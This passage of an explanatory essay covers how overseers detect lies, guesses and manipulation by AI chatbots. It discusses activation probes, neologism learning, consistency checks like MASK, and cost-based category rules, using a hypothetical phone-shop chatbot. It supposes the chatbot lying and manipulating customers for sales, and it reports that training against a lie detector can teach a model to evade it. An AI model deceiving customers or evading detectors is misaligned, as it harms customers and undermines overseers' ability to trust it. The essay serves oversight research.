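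Overseers can also use a probe that extracts more from the activations than a linear probe can. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (FAR.AI's deception team, 2026) points out that a linear probe can extract only what a model represents linearly. It would miss the lies in the earlier example that can be detected only from the product of two numbers.

The probes in *Telling FIBS* read six layers, and the two most elaborate designs combine many positions in the text. The researchers often add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and score the conversation once with the reply "Yes" and once with "No". Subtracting one score from the other cancels anything about the conversation that affects both equally.

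In one test, a hint pushed models away from an answer they otherwise gave consistently. The elaborate probes detected these switches better than probes that read a single position. But comparing the probabilities the model itself gave to the two replies also worked almost perfectly for all but the smallest Qwen models. An overseer should try this comparison first, since it requires no probe.

Adding a follow-up question doesn't always improve lie detection. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, it improved a detector for Llama models greatly on one dataset, slightly on another and not at all on a third. For Qwen models, it made the detector somewhat worse. The question's exact wording seems to matter less. When Cooney and colleagues replaced "Did you lie?" with questions about honesty or truthfulness, median balanced accuracy fell only from 0.82 to 0.79.

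The main work in building a better probe is labelling data. *Telling FIBS* kept the labelling manageable by using mostly falsehoods that contradict something earlier in the conversation. The phone shop can't use this shortcut for a specification that the chatbot learned in training.

If the improved probe works, the shop can hold back any reply the probe marks as a lie. Rewarding the chatbot for passing the probe is riskier. Cundy and Gleave (2025) found in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* that training with a lie detector can make a model honest or teach it to evade the detector, depending partly on the detector's accuracy.

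### Teach the distinction

The direct way to teach a missing distinction is to use finer labels. If graders mark lies, mistakes and guesses separately, the model can lower its loss by telling them apart, just as the image classifier could lower its loss by learning about fur once it was trained on breed labels. But graders then have to work out which is which for every example, and that takes far more work than marking answers "right" or "wrong".

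Like a probe, the model may learn something that only correlates with the labels. Suppose 90 percent of the labelled lies are about fees and 90 percent of the labelled guesses are about phones. A model that learns only to tell fees from phones will be right 90 percent of the time on similar examples, but only half the time when lies and guesses are each split evenly between the two subjects. The overseer should therefore balance the subjects across lies and guesses before training.

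A newer method is to teach the model a new word. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from the premise that people and machines have different concepts. They propose coining such words, which they call *neologisms*, for human concepts that machines lack and for machine concepts that people lack.

A language model represents each word in its vocabulary as a list of numbers, called an embedding. *Neologism learning* adds a word and trains only its embedding, so the model behaves exactly as before whenever the word is absent. The first experiments covered only the length of answers, their variety, and the model's own standard for a good answer.

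The researchers argue for new words, even if a longer English description could express any concept, because long descriptions are cumbersome and hard to combine. A new word would also help the phone shop if its chatbot already uses "lie" for any falsehood, because the chatbot can learn the new word's meaning from the overseer's examples instead.

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven simple concepts in a small Gemma model, using 2,100 examples for each concept. The words for flattery and for wrong answers closed 103 percent of the gap between the model's usual behaviour and the training data, so they worked slightly better than the examples.

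The model's own definitions of the words were less reliable. It defined the word trained on intentionally incorrect answers as meaning incomplete or incoherent ones, so the word may have covered bad answers in general. For a word trained on single-sentence answers, one of the synonyms it gave was "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" cut its average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, even though the synonym looks like an error.

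These experiments taught the model to produce a kind of answer, but an overseer needs it to recognise one. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) compared ways of training for recognition, using pairs of answers to the same request, one with an unwanted trait and one without.

Researchers trained two small Qwen models on new words, written here as ⟨z⟩. Words trained only through requests, such as "Give me a ⟨z⟩ answer", failed the researchers' test in 11 of 12 settings. Words trained through questions, such as which of two answers contains more ⟨z⟩, passed in 17 of 18 runs.

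In larger models, most words identified their trait with 93 to 100 percent accuracy. The words for harassment were less accurate. Each harassment pair contained a toxic reply and a polite rewrite by another model, so the two also differed in style. Africa and Holmes suspect that these words never separated toxicity from style.

Asking the model for a definition wouldn't reliably reveal a missing distinction. For example, the synonyms one model gave most often for a word trained on reckless sports advice were "entity" and "object".

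The method adds only about 20 kilobytes of new numbers per word, and *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) presents it as a substitute for fine-tuning. But the rest of the model stays frozen, so a word that works must rely on a distinction the model could already make. If the model can't make the distinction at all, the overseer has to retrain it.

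Neither labels nor a new word can separate identical examples. If the chatbot is lying in one conversation and guessing in another but gives the same false answer in both, the recognition questions would have to include some evidence of what it believed, such as its answer to a technician.

### Look for evidence outside the activations

Suppose the probe flags a reply in which the chatbot tells a customer that a phone is waterproof. The overseer checks the manufacturer's specification and finds that the phone isn't. The reply is false, but it could still be a lie, an honest mistake or a guess.

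She then asks the chatbot about the phone in a context where it has no reason to lie. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) does this by asking a neutral question three times, then asking two questions about related details. It counts the model as having a belief only if all five answers are consistent.

If the chatbot consistently indicates that the phone isn't waterproof, its answer to the customer was probably a lie. If it consistently indicates that the phone is waterproof, it probably made an honest mistake. If its answers vary, it was probably guessing.

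If the chatbot's answers when guessing were independent coin tosses, all five would contradict its original reply one time in 32, making the guess look like a lie. Earlier, the coarse probe raised 2,880 alarms, for 95 lies, 1,805 guesses and 980 replies that the chatbot believed. If the test worked perfectly on the lies and the believed replies, it would keep all 95 lies, about 56 guesses and none of the believed replies. Precision would rise from 3.3 to 63 percent, and checking the remaining alarms would take about 13 hours instead of 240. The test would require asking the chatbot 14,400 extra questions.

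Real guesses may be biased toward one answer. If every guess had an 80 percent chance of contradicting the original reply each time, about 590 would pass and precision would be only 14 percent.

The neutral context should differ from the original as little as possible. *Telling FIBS* removes only the pressure or incentive to say something false. The phone shop's overseer should therefore delete the instruction to increase sales but keep the customer's wording and any product information in the instructions, because changing either could make an honest error look like a lie.

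A chatbot that keeps lying when it has no incentive to would still seem mistaken, so the overseer should also check its past actions. If it tells a customer that a phone is waterproof, but last week it rejected another customer's warranty claim because the same model isn't, its actions contradict its sales talk. This check works only if the chatbot can take actions and the shop keeps records of them.

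A suspected case of manipulation takes more work to check. Suppose the chatbot sends a customer the earlier warning that her photos aren't backed up, but the server log shows a backup from the night before. The overseer can give the chatbot the same customer records without the sales target and ask whether the photos are backed up. If it answers yes, the warning was a lie meant to frighten her, which counts as manipulation on a trickery account. If it consistently answers no because its records are out of date, the warning was an honest mistake.

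If the chatbot's records don't mention backups, the overseer can test whether its warning depends on being true by comparing 1,000 customers whose accounts show a backup with 1,000 whose accounts show none. If the chatbot sent the warning to 400 people in each group, its information about backups didn't affect whom it warned, which is evidence of the indifference that Klenk counts as manipulation. If it sent the warning to 400 people without backups and only 5 with them, it was probably aiming the warning at the right people. The comparison shows only the overall pattern, so it can't establish what happened in any one conversation.

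None of this evidence shows how the message affected the customer's reasoning. The shop could tell everyone who bought the service whether they already had a backup, and offer refunds. If most of those who had one wanted their money back, the false claim was probably why they bought the service. Nagging and guilt trips based on facts are harder to test, because there is no false claim to check.

### Write rules for the whole category

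If lies and guesses remain mixed, the shop can choose a response that suits both. It could hold every flagged reply until an employee checks it, but the checks would take 240 hours a month and delay 980 replies that need no correction.

The employees will also make errors. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports that people wrongly dismiss an AI's confident accusations of lying. The study used 406 personal stories about events such as surgery and car accidents, half of them deceptive. A reviewer who sees only a high lie score may therefore dismiss a correct alarm. Showing the reviewer the specification and the chatbot's neutral answers would at least give them something to check the score against.

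The shop could also restrict the whole category. Suppose a fraction *p* of the cases do harm *h* each, and the rest bring a benefit *b*. Banning all of them is better than allowing all of them when *ph* > (1 − *p*)*b*, which is the same as

*p* > *b*/(*b* + *h*)

With the earlier values for fair persuasion and manipulation, the threshold is 20 percent, the same point at which the reward model's score changed sign. If a wrong answer about whether a swollen battery is safe to charge does 200 times as much harm as a right answer does good, the threshold is about 0.5 percent. The shop should then forbid unsupported answers about batteries, even though most of the blocked guesses might have been right.

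A rule for the whole category can avoid disputes about where manipulation begins. If the chatbot may offer insurance only once per conversation, it can't nag, and nobody has to decide whether nagging is manipulation. The shop could also ban sales pitches to customers who say they can't pay their bills. Some of those customers would miss a fair offer of a cheaper plan, so such a rule makes sense only where the likely harm outweighs that loss.

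### Claim only what the monitor detects

The easiest remedy is to describe the monitor accurately. *Telling FIBS*, for example, does not claim to detect an intention to deceive. In the phone shop, 66 percent of the coarse probe's alarms flag unsupported answers and only 3 percent flag lies, so the overseer's reports would be more accurate if she called the alarms "unsupported answers".

She can still estimate how many of the alarms are lies by investigating a random sample. If she examines 200 alarms and finds 7 lies, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of lies is about 1.7 to 7 percent, or roughly 50 to 200 lies among all the alarms. Examining 200 alarms takes about 17 hours at five minutes each. A sample this size is enough to show that most of the alarms aren't lies, but not whether lying doubled the next month. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling, she would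 need to examine about 750 alarms each month, which would take more than 60 hours.
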